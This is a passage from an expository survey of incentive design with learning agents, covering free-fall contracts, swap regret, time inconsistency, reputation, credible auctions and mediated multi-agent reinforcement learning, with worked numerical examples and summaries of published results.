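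Now suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and the authority pays 2 for success in the first 500 and nothing after that. In each of the first 500 rounds, the agent makes a high effort and gains 0.5, while the authority earns 1.5. By then, the running totals for medium and high effort are both 250.

Each unpaid round then takes 1 off the total for high effort and 0.5 off the total for medium effort. The agent drops to medium effort almost at once and stays there, because the total for medium effort doesn't fall to zero, the total for low effort, until round 1,000. Until then the authority pays nothing and has an even chance in every round of a project worth 4, so it earns an average of 2 per round. Over the whole game it averages 1.75 per round. The agent gains 250 in the first half and loses 250 in the second, so its average gain is zero.

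The agent ends the game with zero total earnings and no regret, even though it worked unpaid for half the game. Choosing low or medium effort in every round would also have earned it zero, and choosing high effort in every round would have lost it 250.

*Swap regret* detects the problem. It is the most an agent could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action it used and making that replacement in every round where it used the action. Here the agent made a medium effort only in the unpaid rounds. Switching to low effort in those 500 rounds would have saved it 0.5 each time, so its swap regret is 250, or 0.25 per round over the whole game. A *no-swap-regret* learner's swap regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, so it cannot keep working unpaid for half of a long game.

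A learner that forgets is also harder to exploit in this way. The Q-learner described earlier moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If every reward equalled its average, it would give up after 11 unpaid rounds.

### The published theorem

Guruganesh and colleagues call this arrangement a *free-fall contract*, because the agent falls through its levels of effort once the pay stops. In their example, success is worth 1, and the three levels of effort succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 and cost 0, 1/6 and 1/2. The best fixed contract earns the authority 1/3 per round. Paying slightly over 2/3 for half the rounds and nothing afterwards earns it about 5/12, or 25 per cent more, compared with a gain of about 17 per cent in the illustration above.

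When a project can only succeed or fail, the best free-fall contract guarantees the authority at least as much against mean-based agents as any other sequence of payments. The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of payments and improves it step by step. Payments that vary while the agent keeps to one level of effort can be replaced by their average without changing the result. Where the agent is indifferent between two levels, a tiny extra payment moves it to the more productive one. If the authority is still paying something while the agent's effort declines, it does at least as well by moving that money to the start.

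With more than two possible outcomes, the result still holds if the authority can only scale a single payment schedule up or down, but it fails if the authority can also change how much it pays for one outcome relative to another. A computer search found a case with four actions and four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round and another contract earns at least 0.764.

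Exploitation can leave the agent better off than a fixed contract would. Suppose success is worth 100 to the authority, and the agent has four levels of effort, which succeed with probability 0, 1/10, 1/2 and 1 and cost the agent 0, 1, 35 and 81. The best fixed payment for success is 10. The agent then chooses the second level, which earns the authority 9 per round and gives the agent no net gain. A payment of 92 would get the agent to choose the top level, but the authority would earn only 8.

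If the authority instead pays 92 for about 92 per cent of the rounds and nothing afterwards, it averages 11.2 and the agent averages 7.5. The generous payments are worthwhile for the authority because it earns 50 in the unpaid rounds, when the agent works at the third level. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases do not depend on a rare choice of numbers, and that the agent's gain can be many times what it would be under the best fixed contract. A no-swap-regret agent would not get this larger gain, because the authority could do no better than offer it the fixed payment of 10.

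### An uncertain end date

A free-fall contract depends on the authority knowing when the game will end. If the game in the first illustration stops after 500 rounds, the authority has earned no more than it would have from a fixed payment. If it continues past round 1,000, the authority can pay 1 for success from then on and go back to earning 1.5 per round. Its lead of 250 is 17 per cent of what a fixed payment would have earned it after 1,000 rounds, 8 per cent after 2,000 and less than 2 per cent after 10,000.

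The authority could try to repeat the trick, but it would first have to pay enough to rebuild the agent's good record. Guruganesh and colleagues show that this prevents it from staying ahead indefinitely. If the range of possible end dates is wide enough, the authority cannot guarantee any given percentage advantage over the best fixed contract at every date in that range. Some smaller advantage is always possible, however, if a free-fall contract would beat a fixed one when the end date is known. Agents may therefore be safer in an open-ended relationship, even if they are simple learners.

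### An authority that makes no promises

An authority that uses a free-fall contract breaks no promise if it never said how long the pay would last. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, ask what an authority can earn without making promises. In each round, the agent first decides how it will respond to each possible signal. The authority, which may already know the agent's plan, then chooses its signals and terms.

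They compare the authority's average earnings with $U^*$, which is the most it could earn per round if it committed to its terms in advance and the agent always chose its best response. In the first illustration, $U^*$ is 1.5. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ be a bound on the agent's total regret over $T$ rounds and $\mathrm{SReg}(T)$ a bound on its total swap regret, where the agent may choose a different replacement for each signal. Against a no-regret agent, the authority can secure at least

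$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}}\right)$$

and against a no-swap-regret agent it can earn at most

$$U^* + O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SReg}(T)}{T}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constants that depend on the game. These results assume that payoffs are bounded and that each of the agent's actions is sometimes the best one.

The authority can secure the lower amount just by offering the same suitable terms in every round. It needs to know the agent's regret bound but not its algorithm. The agent learns the terms from experience, so given enough time, an authority that nobody believes can do nearly as well as one that can commit to its terms.

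The upper limit holds even if the authority knows the agent's algorithm and keeps changing its terms. Lin and Chen prove this by treating each action the agent chooses as if the authority had recommended it. Low swap regret means the agent could gain very little by departing from any of these recommendations. Over the whole game, the agent therefore responds almost as well as it would to an authority that had committed to its average terms, and such an authority cannot earn more than $U^*$.

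The two gaps shrink at different rates. If regret and swap regret are both $\sqrt{T}$, each averages 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, the authority might then fall short of $U^*$ by 0.1 but can exceed it by only 0.01. The shortfall can be larger because an agent with an average loss of 0.01 might take an action that is worse for itself by 0.1 in one round out of ten. In those rounds, the authority could lose everything it would have earned, even though the agent loses little. Lin and Chen give an example in which the authority cannot avoid a shortfall of this order.

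The upper limit does not apply to mean-based agents, and the authority can exploit them with information as well as money. In an example from Lin and Chen, the authority knows something about the world that the agent does not. It gives its signals one meaning for the first half of the game, then reverses that meaning. The agent still interprets them largely by their past meaning, so the authority does significantly better than $U^*$.

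### When the agent has private information

Lin and Chen point out that the upper limit can fail if the agent has private information, such as how much it values an item in an auction. Earlier research found that an authority can sometimes do much better than $U^*$ in such games, even against a no-swap-regret agent. One reason is that an authority that commits to its terms usually has to leave some of the gains to agents whose preferences it cannot see, so there is more left to take. The exact limit in these cases is still unknown.

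This exception matters for the authorities discussed earlier. For example, the tax planner in the AI Economist could not see the agents' skill. Low swap regret alone may not protect an agent from an authority like this.

Private information also gives the agent an advantage. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) consider an authority that sees an agent's choices but not its rewards. The authority estimates those rewards from the incentives it has offered and the agent's resulting choices. Its average loss, compared with an authority that knew all the rewards, approaches zero over time. This holds for almost any learning agent that does not choose the wrong action too often.

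Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent does not try to learn how the authority works. An agent that did could try to distort the authority's estimates. Suppose an authority wants an agent to switch to an action that lowers the agent's reward by 1, and raises its offer by 0.1 each round until the agent accepts. An agent that responds honestly accepts 1.1 and gains 0.1 per round from then on. An agent that understands the procedure can refuse ten more offers and accept 2.1. It gives up 1 in total while it waits, then gains 1.1 per round.

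### Misleading one's own agent

The owner of a learning agent can manipulate others without changing the agent's algorithm. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who tell their software what they want and then let it play a repeated game for them. They often do better by misreporting what they want than by telling the truth.

In one example, two firms each use a no-regret agent to decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both owners report this cost truthfully, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one owner instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. But the other owner has the same incentive. When neither can gain by changing its report, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

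This example has no authority, but the same behaviour could mislead one. Suppose an authority encourages cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by giving each agent the smallest bonus that makes cooperating as good as defecting, which is 2. If an owner tells its agent that defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 7 instead of 5, the agent won't cooperate for a bonus of less than 4. The agent is acting honestly on the reward it was given, so an authority that examined its algorithm would find nothing wrong.

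Yang and colleagues argue that truthful reporting is mostly not a concern when an agent's preferences are just its reward function. This argument is less convincing when the agent has an owner who writes the reward function and collects the payments.

### Pretending to be someone else

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that manipulation is often harder than these examples suggest. In earlier studies, an agent could report a false profile and the authority would believe it immediately. In their model, a regulator infers the profile from the agent's past choices, so an agent faking a profile has to make the choices that someone with that profile would make.

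The regulator offers an incentive for a sustainable choice, such as cycling. It has a fixed list of profiles and offers more to people who are less keen to cycle. An agent with the keenest profile can imitate a less keen one to get a larger incentive. Araldo and colleagues divide the effect into a *gain from manipulation*, from being offered more, and a *cost of manipulation*, from making choices the agent doesn't like. The agent benefits from imitating only if the gain is greater than the cost.

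Suppose a keen cyclist values a day of cycling at 1 more than a day of driving and cycles on 60 per cent of days. The regulator offers keen cyclists nothing and offers drivers, who cycle on 20 per cent of days, an incentive of 1 for each day they cycle. For simplicity, assume the incentive does not change how often anyone cycles.

An honest cyclist gets 0.6 per day on average. If it could declare itself a driver, it would get $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. But if it has to behave like a driver, it gets $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, even after it has fooled the regulator completely. It receives the incentive only when it cycles, and pretending to be a driver means cycling less.

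Araldo and colleagues prove that imitation cannot pay in any round $t$ for which

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

Here $C$ is the lowest cost of manipulation at any of the incentives on offer, and $R$ is how much the imitator's average payoff rises between the lowest incentive and the highest. $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's patterns of choice when it behaves honestly and when it imitates, and it measures how quickly the agent's choices reveal which it is doing. In the cycling example, $C$ is 0.4, $R$ is 0.2 and $D$ is about 0.38, so the formula rules out profitable imitation for the first 21 days. Permanent imitation is never profitable in this example, so the formula understates how long imitation remains unprofitable.

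A smaller $D$ means that the regulator finds it harder to tell the profiles apart, and the formula then gives a longer period of protection if nothing else changes. Araldo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about agents' profiles can help the regulator by discouraging manipulation. But an agent usually also gives up less when it imitates a profile that is hard to distinguish from its own, so manipulation may still be profitable even though the cap on its gain is lower.

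They also ran simulations based on travel choices in London, with three profiles that favoured cycling, public transport and driving. The incentives for cycling were £0, £0.10 and £0.90. The agent lost more than it gained by manipulating a regulator that had to learn its profile, but it benefited from manipulation when the regulator believed the false profile immediately. This supports the main argument, but the incentives were small, and an imitator that seldom cycled would seldom have collected them.

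The most important assumption is that the agent picks one profile and imitates it in every round. Araldo and colleagues justify this by saying that people have a limited ability to plan, and they explicitly rule out the long-term strategies that a reinforcement learner might find. In the cycling example, an agent could behave like a driver for 100 days and then return to its normal habits. If the regulator gives every past choice equal weight, it would take about 88 more days to recognise the agent as a keen cyclist. The agent would lose roughly 0.2 per day in the first period and gain 0.6 per day in the second, so its total gain would comfortably exceed its total loss.

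This reverses the roles in a free-fall contract. The agent builds up a record and then takes advantage of it, while the regulator adjusts too slowly. The limits on manipulation by people who follow simple habits are therefore weak evidence of similar limits for software agents that plan ahead.

### What an agent's learning rule protects

Low swap regret protects an agent even if the agent doesn't know the authority's motives or trust its announcements. If the agent has no private information, the authority cannot do much better in a long game by changing its terms than it could have by committing to fixed ones.

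This protection doesn't guarantee the agent good terms, and a better learning rule would not help if the authority's fixed terms are bad. In the first illustration, the authority can pay 1 for success in every round, which leaves the agent with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the authority can keep levying a fine of 0.9 and keeping the money, because both agents already respond to the fine as well as they can.

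Learning with low swap regret also takes longer. For an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ possible signals, Lin and Chen give bounds of order $\sqrt{|A||S|T}$ for total regret and $|A|\sqrt{|S|T}$ for total swap regret. With 100 actions, the second bound is ten times the first, so the agent needs a hundred times as many rounds to get the same guarantee per round. The results also assume that the same game is repeated, but in most of the environments described earlier, an agent's actions change the state and therefore its later choices.

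Finally, every guarantee of this kind concerns an average over many rounds. If the authority fails to pay a lone stag hunter the insurance it promised, the hunter may learn not to rely on the promise again, but learning cannot recover what the hunter has already lost.

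## When will an authority keep its promises?

A stag hunter that relies on the authority's insurance needs to know in advance whether the authority will pay. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) ask how much a party can achieve if everyone is certain that it keeps its promises. The party can only observe the agents' actions and promise payments that depend on those actions. It can't fine the agents, forbid actions or change the rules of the game.

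They also assume very little about the agents. An agent merely avoids any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The promises *implement* an outcome if this leaves the agents with nothing else to choose, and $k$ is the most that the party then has to pay. For a single outcome $z$, in which agent $i$ chooses $z_i$ and the others choose $z_{-i}$, the lowest possible cost is

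$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big]$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff before any payments. Each term is the most that an agent could gain by being the only one to depart from $z$. The party must also promise enough to make $z_i$ the best action when other agents depart from $z$, but it never has to pay that money, because the others have no reason to depart either.

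In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so paying both agents to cooperate costs 2 + 2 = 4 per round. The authority could promise a cooperator 2 if the other agent cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. Cooperating is then as good as defecting if the other agent cooperates, and better if it defects. If cooperating must be strictly better in both cases, the cost is slightly above 4.

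The authority can implement mutual stag hunting at zero cost, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to leave the hunt. Promising to pay 4 to an agent that hunts stag alone is enough. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in any finite game, an outcome can be implemented at zero cost exactly when it is an equilibrium.

Promises that cost nothing to keep can also lead agents to a worse equilibrium. If the party promises 2 to any agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, that agent gets 5, compared with 4 for hunting stag too. Hare is now dominant, so both agents hunt it and get 3. The party again pays nothing, because neither agent hunts stag. Always keeping its promises is therefore not evidence that the party has good intentions.

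*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies the formula to a city that wants a robotaxi company and a public transport operator to run their services in a particular way. The city has to pay the sum of what each operator would gain if it alone departed from the plan. This sum is much easier to calculate than the equilibrium the operators would reach under each possible policy, which the usual approach requires the city to predict. The operators must still believe that the city will pay.

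### How much belief a promise needs

Agents in the prisoner's dilemma receive a payment every round, so they soon have evidence about whether the authority pays. Agents in the stag hunt never receive a payment if the promise works, so it can influence them only if they believe it.

Let $p$ again be the probability that the authority would pay. A lone hunter expects $4p$, so stag is dominant only if $p$ is above three quarters. The authority could make up for doubt by promising more. With a promise of 30, any $p$ above 0.1 is enough. But learning agents explore, and if one hunts stag alone, the authority owes it 30 instead of 4 and has a much stronger reason not to pay. An agent that understands this may trust the larger promise less.

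### The temptation after the agents have acted

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that an authority may break its promises even if everyone agrees on what is good for society and the authority wants only that.

Their simplest case has two periods. The authority chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the agents make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ measures how well society does. The agents look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect in the second period. By the time the second period arrives, that decision is in the past. The authority then does best to choose $\pi_2$ so that

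$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

An authority that fixed both policies at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The policy that agents expect affects what they do in the first period. This effect matters when the authority makes its plan, but not when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

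Kydland and Prescott's example is a government that doesn't want people to build on a flood plain. Suppose a settlement there is worth 2 to its residents, a flood would do 10 in damage, and levees cost the government 5. The government announces that it will never build levees. If the residents believe it, they stay away. But once the houses are there, spending 5 to prevent a loss of 10 is the right decision, so the government builds the levees. If the residents foresee this, they move in, and society ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had settled there.

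An authority that rewards cooperation has the same temptation to break its promise. Suppose that, as in MetaGrad, its score is the agents' rewards from the environment minus the incentives it gives them. Once both agents have cooperated, giving them the promised 4 lowers that score by 4 and cannot change what they did, although the authority in MetaGrad has no way to withhold it.

A plain Q-learner's estimates depend only on past rewards, so $\partial x_1/\partial \pi_2$ is zero and the extra term disappears. Kydland and Prescott acknowledge that their objection fails when expectations depend mechanically on the past. An authority dealing with such agents will still want to follow the plan that was best at the start. This does not protect the agents, because that plan may be a free-fall contract.

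Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that used a tax credit to stabilise investment. It chose the best credit assuming firms would keep investing as before. When the firms adapted, the government re-estimated their behaviour and chose again. In one example, the first two revisions helped, but results deteriorated after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than never varying the credit. In another, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with each revision. The firms predict policy correctly, which few learning agents can do, but any authority that keeps re-optimising against agents that respond to it could face the same problem.

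### What a reputation is worth

In a repeated relationship, an authority may pay for past cooperation to get more of it in the future. A simple calculation, not taken from published work, illustrates how strong this motive is.

Suppose the authority gains $v$ from each round in which the agents comply, owes them $b$ for it, and discounts each later round by a factor $\delta$. If it always pays, its total is

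$$(v-b) + \delta(v-b) + \delta^2(v-b) + \dots = \frac{v-b}{1-\delta}$$

If it stops paying, the agents comply for another $k$ rounds and then never again. Its total is

$$v + \delta v + \dots + \delta^{k-1}v = \frac{v(1-\delta^k)}{1-\delta}$$

Keeping its word is at least as good if $v - b \ge v(1-\delta^k)$, which simplifies to

$$b \le \delta^k v$$

With $v = 10$, $b = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 4.3 when $k$ is 8 and 3.9 when $k$ is 9. So the authority keeps paying only if the agents would give up within eight rounds.

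Slow learning weakens the authority's reason to pay. The Q-learner that had come to expect a bonus of 4 cooperated for seven rounds after the bonus stopped, and an authority with these numbers would keep paying it. If the same agent had a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would cooperate for 14 unpaid rounds. The most the authority would willingly pay would then fall to 2.3, so it would stop paying the bonus. A more patient authority can tolerate slower learners. With $\delta = 0.99$, a payment of 4 remains worthwhile up to $k = 91$ unpaid rounds.

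*Trust and Betrayals* (2020), a theoretical study of reputation, reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. When the other side learns slowly, each betrayal does less damage to a patient player's reputation, so the player can betray more often without losing the other side's trust.

An agent that reacts very quickly may leave an honest authority. If one payment in a hundred goes missing by accident, an agent that leaves for good after the first missed payment stays for only 100 rounds on average. The calculation also assumes that the relationship has no known end, because in a final round the authority has no future compliance to lose.

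An authority may want a reputation for doing what it announces rather than for always doing the same thing, especially if its circumstances change. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), a patient player announces what it intends to do in each round, and a series of short-lived opponents can see whether it kept its word in earlier rounds. A reputation for honesty can secure the player a high payoff if its opponents are unsure which actions are available to it at the time, but without this uncertainty its payoff may be low.

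### Keeping account of what the authority owes

In a task with several steps, an authority may want to reward an early action much later. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal that sees which states the agent reaches but not the actions it takes to reach them. The agent is farsighted, meaning it maximises its total expected earnings minus the cost of its effort.

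Here the principal needs to base payments on more than the current state. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the principal prefers the one that is harder for the agent. The principal can threaten to withhold later payments from an agent that takes the easy route, but only if payments depend on the route as well as the state. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, so the principal can't list a payment for each one.

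Bollini and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the *promise*, which is what the agent should expect to earn from now on, net of effort, if it follows the principal's recommendations. At each step, the current state and promise determine the contract, and the next state determines the new promise.

Suppose the current promise is 3. Working costs the agent 1 and gives it an even chance of reaching a good state instead of a bad one. Idling costs nothing, but the chance is only one in five. The principal pays nothing now and sets the next promise at 6 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. Working is then worth

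$$\tfrac12 \times 6 + \tfrac12 \times 2 - 1 = 3$$

which matches the current promise, while idling is worth only $0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.8$. The agent works, although the principal can't see whether it does.

Bollini and colleagues call such a policy *honest* if the numbers add up this way at every step. They prove that some honest policy earns the principal as much as any policy that uses the full history, and give an efficient algorithm for finding one nearly as good.

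This kind of honesty means only that the accounts are correct. The method assumes that the principal commits to its entire policy before the agent starts. If the principal could choose again when the agent reached the good state, the effort that earned the promise of 6 would be in the past, and the principal would offer only what it needed to motivate the remaining work. Bollini and colleagues contrast their model with two others from the same period, in which the contract has to be the principal's best choice at every state and step. Such a principal still has to honour the contract for the current step, but it can't use distant promises or threats, so it may earn less.

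### Enforcement from outside

If reputation is too weak, an outside penalty may make up the difference. Suppose the authority in the reputation example loses a deposit $F$ as soon as it misses a payment. It then keeps its word if

$$b \le \delta^k v + (1-\delta)F$$

If agents keep complying for 11 rounds without being paid, reputation alone supports payments of only 3.1. A deposit of about 8.6, a little over two payments, is enough to support payments of 4. If the penalty arrives ten rounds late, the deposit has to be almost 25.

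Some experiments with learning agents build perfect enforcement into the environment. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they must carry out the joint plan. Otherwise, they act freely. This setup tests whether agents can learn which commitments are worth making, but not whether they would keep them voluntarily.

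Enforcement also has to be visible to the agents. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (2026), the economist Hongcheng Li considers a borrower who offers investors an interest rate. If she defaults, a court gives her assets to the investors, so she repays only when her debt is no larger than her assets. In Li's example, a borrower with assets of 0.39 can credibly offer at most 30 per cent and gains 0.21 from the deal. With assets of 0.75 or more, she can offer 50 per cent, attract more investment and gain 0.25.

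If investors can't see the assets, both borrowers gain only 0.21. Suppose the richer borrower could attract more money by offering 50 per cent. The poorer one would make the same offer and then default. Investors who feared this would hold back, and the richer borrower could do better with a lower rate that appeals only to someone who means to repay. Li proves that, by this logic, every borrower ends up with the terms of the least reliable one. The proof relies on a standard assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers.

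By the same reasoning, an authority that has set aside a large deposit without telling the agents may gain no trust by doing so. Publishing information about the deposit helps only if it rules out the worst case the agents had in mind. Li's result concerns a single transaction between sophisticated parties, and he notes that studies of repeated relationships have reached the opposite conclusion. Agents that learn from experience might come to recognise a reliable authority without seeing its deposit.

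### Rules that agents cannot check

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest that changes to the rules take effect only after two years, which would leave little room for opportunism. Such a delay would also keep a learning agent's estimates up to date for longer.

But announcing a rule doesn't help if nobody can tell when the authority breaks it. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies this problem for an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are \$100 and \$80. The auctioneer can charge the winner \$99 and pretend that somebody else bid that much. The winner can't tell, because an honest auctioneer might also have charged \$99.

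Akbarpour and Li call a deviation *safe* if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation of this kind. A mechanism is *credible* if no safe deviation is more profitable for the auctioneer than following the rules.

"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties. The auction can be *static*, meaning each bidder makes one sealed bid; *strategy-proof*, meaning truthful bidding is best whatever the others do; and *credible*, meaning the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways bidders wouldn't detect. The result assumes, among other things, that only the winner pays. A second-price auction is static and strategy-proof but not credible. A first-price auction is static and credible, since the winner knows that the price is its own bid, but bidders do better by bidding less than their true value. An ascending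 auction is strategy-proof and credible, since an auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks driving away the real bidder, but it takes many rounds.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the first-price auction loses its credibility if the seller has private information. In the paper's example, each of two bidders values an item at either 1 or 2. Under the rules, a seller with no costs sets a minimum price of 1, and a seller with a cost of 0.7 sets it at 2. A seller with no costs receives a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder. She then pretends to the second bidder that her cost is 0.7 and asks for 2. The second bidder accepts half the time, and otherwise she still has the first bid, so she expects about 1.83 instead of 1.67. If she had to announce her minimum price publicly, both bidders would hear the same figure and this trick would fail.

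The same problem can arise in the scheme Baumann describes, in which each agent receives an extra reward equal to what all the others earn. Suppose four agents earn 10 each, so the authority owes each of them 30. It pays each agent 24 and says the others earned only 8 each. An agent that sees only its own earnings can't refute this. If agents never discover the shortfall, they go on complying indefinitely. In the reputation calculation, this means $k$ grows without limit and $\delta^k v$ approaches zero, so the authority has no reputational reason to pay in full.

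Some incentives are much easier to check. In the commons of Cheang and colleagues, an agent's fine depends on its own consumption and the announced limit, so the agent can work out what it owes. A stag hunter that gets 0 knows that it hunted alone and whether the insurance arrived. But an agent can't tell from its own fine whether the authority also fined everyone else, and in a social dilemma it relies on that too. Publishing everyone's earnings and fines would help because each agent could check its own entry, but a false entry might still go unnoticed if it benefited the agent concerned.

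Cryptography can do some of this checking. One two-round auction is truthful and maximises revenue, and the auctioneer can't profit from cheating without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes extensions that need only a public broadcast channel, not a blockchain. These methods can show that an authority followed its rule on the data it received, but not that a sensor correctly recorded who hunted stag.

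### When binding promises make things worse

Even perfect enforcement may not lead to good outcomes, because the party making the promise chooses what to promise. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies this with two players and no central authority. A sender will learn something that a receiver needs to know, such as whether a product is defective. Before the sender learns it, one or both players can commit to payments that depend on the truth and on the receiver's action. Somebody later verifies the truth and enforces the payments.

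Such a promise can work without costing anything, like the insurance in the stag hunt. Suppose a product is priced at 6 and is worth 10 to a customer if it is sound and nothing if it is defective, with even odds. Its expected value is 5, so the customer won't buy it without advice, and can't trust the advice of a shopkeeper who profits from every sale. If the shopkeeper commits to paying the customer 7 for any defective product sold, selling one loses money. The shopkeeper then recommends only sound products, the customer follows the advice, and no compensation is due.

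Geffner finds that the results depend on who can commit and in what order. If the sender commits first, every equilibrium has a total payoff at least as high as the best outcome possible when the receiver must take the same action in every case, but sometimes no equilibrium is fully efficient. If the receiver commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, though there may also be equilibria with a lower total payoff than any equilibrium without commitments. The total payoff can also be that low if both commit at once.

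Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie found that binding promises can destroy a good equilibrium in games without private information. Each player uses its promises to shift the outcome in its own favour, even when this lowers the total payoff. An authority with its own aims could do the same, and keeping its promises more reliably would make them more effective for this purpose.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proposes that players commit to side payments gradually. In each round, every player can pledge only a small additional amount, and the process continues only if all agree. Starting from almost any equilibrium, this procedure can reach every outcome that maximises total welfare and leaves each player better off than in that equilibrium. A player that dislikes how the promises are developing can stop the process before they become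 large.

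## Does it help if agents can refuse or choose the authority?

Most of the learning agents described so far cannot refuse the authority's fines and bonuses. If agents can refuse, an authority that wants them to join has to meet a *participation constraint*, meaning each agent must expect to do at least as well under the authority as outside it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this constraint rules out the authority that keeps a fine of 0.9 for every defection, because agents do better without that authority. But it still permits very poor terms. Suppose an authority gets both agents to cooperate and charges each a membership fee. Any fee up to 2 leaves an agent with at least the 1 it would get outside, so the authority can keep the whole gain from cooperation. If mutual defection paid −10 instead of 1, the fee could be as high as 13, so an agent's consent is weaker evidence that the terms are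 good when its outside option is worse.

### When the outside option depends on who else joins

Suppose the authority fines only defectors who have joined, and the fine is 2.5. If both agents join, they cooperate and get 3 each. If only one joins, it cooperates to avoid the fine and gets 0, while the outsider defects and gets 5. If neither joins, both defect and get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with joining in place of cooperating, so neither agent joins.

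The authority can solve this by operating only if everyone joins. An agent that refuses then gets 1 whatever the other agent does, and an agent that joins gets 3 if the other does too. But unanimity is hard to reach in large groups, especially while agents are still exploring. If each agent independently accepts 95 per cent of the time, everyone accepts about two-thirds of the time in a group of eight, and less than 1 per cent of the time in a group of 100.

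Letting agents choose between authorities raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two agents belong to an authority that leaves them with 2 each, and a rival would leave them with 2.5 each. If only one agent switches, neither authority can operate and both agents get 1. It is therefore worth switching only if an agent thinks the other has a more than 40 per cent chance of switching too. This is a stag hunt, and the agents may stay with the worse authority even though both would prefer the rival.

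### A mediator that acts for its members

Here, a *mediator* chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator alongside the agents. The agents that delegate form a coalition, and the mediator learns a separate policy for each possible coalition.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it yields a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the other agent delegates too. In the experiment, which used slightly different payoffs, each agent learned to delegate about 96 per cent of the time. Without a mediator, both almost always defected.

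Agents can delegate only once every $k$ steps, and the mediator then controls them for $k$ steps. This *commitment window* affects what they will accept. In one two-step game, mutual cooperation gives one agent −1 in the first step and 2 in the second, while mutual defection gives it 0 in both. The agent delegated in the first step about 1 per cent of the time when it could decide at each step, but 99 per cent of the time when it had to decide for both steps together, because cooperation gave it a total of 1. A longer window therefore lets the mediator offset a loss now with a gain later, but an agent that has misjudged the mediator has to wait longer to leave.

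The mediator tries to maximise the total reward of the coalition's members. Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator that does only this *naive*, and compare it with one that must also meet two constraints. Let $V_i(C)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when the coalition is $C$. The constraints are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C\setminus\{i\})\big] \quad \text{if } i \text{ is in } C$$

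$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C\cup\{i\})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C)\big] \quad \text{if } i \text{ is not in } C$$

where the averages are over the coalitions that form. In words, members should do at least as well as they would by leaving, and outsiders should do no better than they would by joining.

To enforce these constraints, the mediator chooses member $i$'s actions as if its own reward were

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j$$

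The weight $\lambda_i$ rises while member $i$ would do better outside, and $\mu_j$ rises while outsider $j$ would do worse by joining. Because of the minus sign, the mediator can gain by reducing what outsiders earn.

### What the constraints change

One experiment shows how the right to refuse can restrain an authority that maximizes only the agents' total payoff. Agents A and B play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 2 each and mutual defection gives 1 each. B can also sacrifice itself, which gives A 5 and B nothing. This outcome has the highest total, so the naive mediator usually sacrificed B when both agents delegated. B learned to refuse, and both agents ended up with the mutual-defection payoffs.

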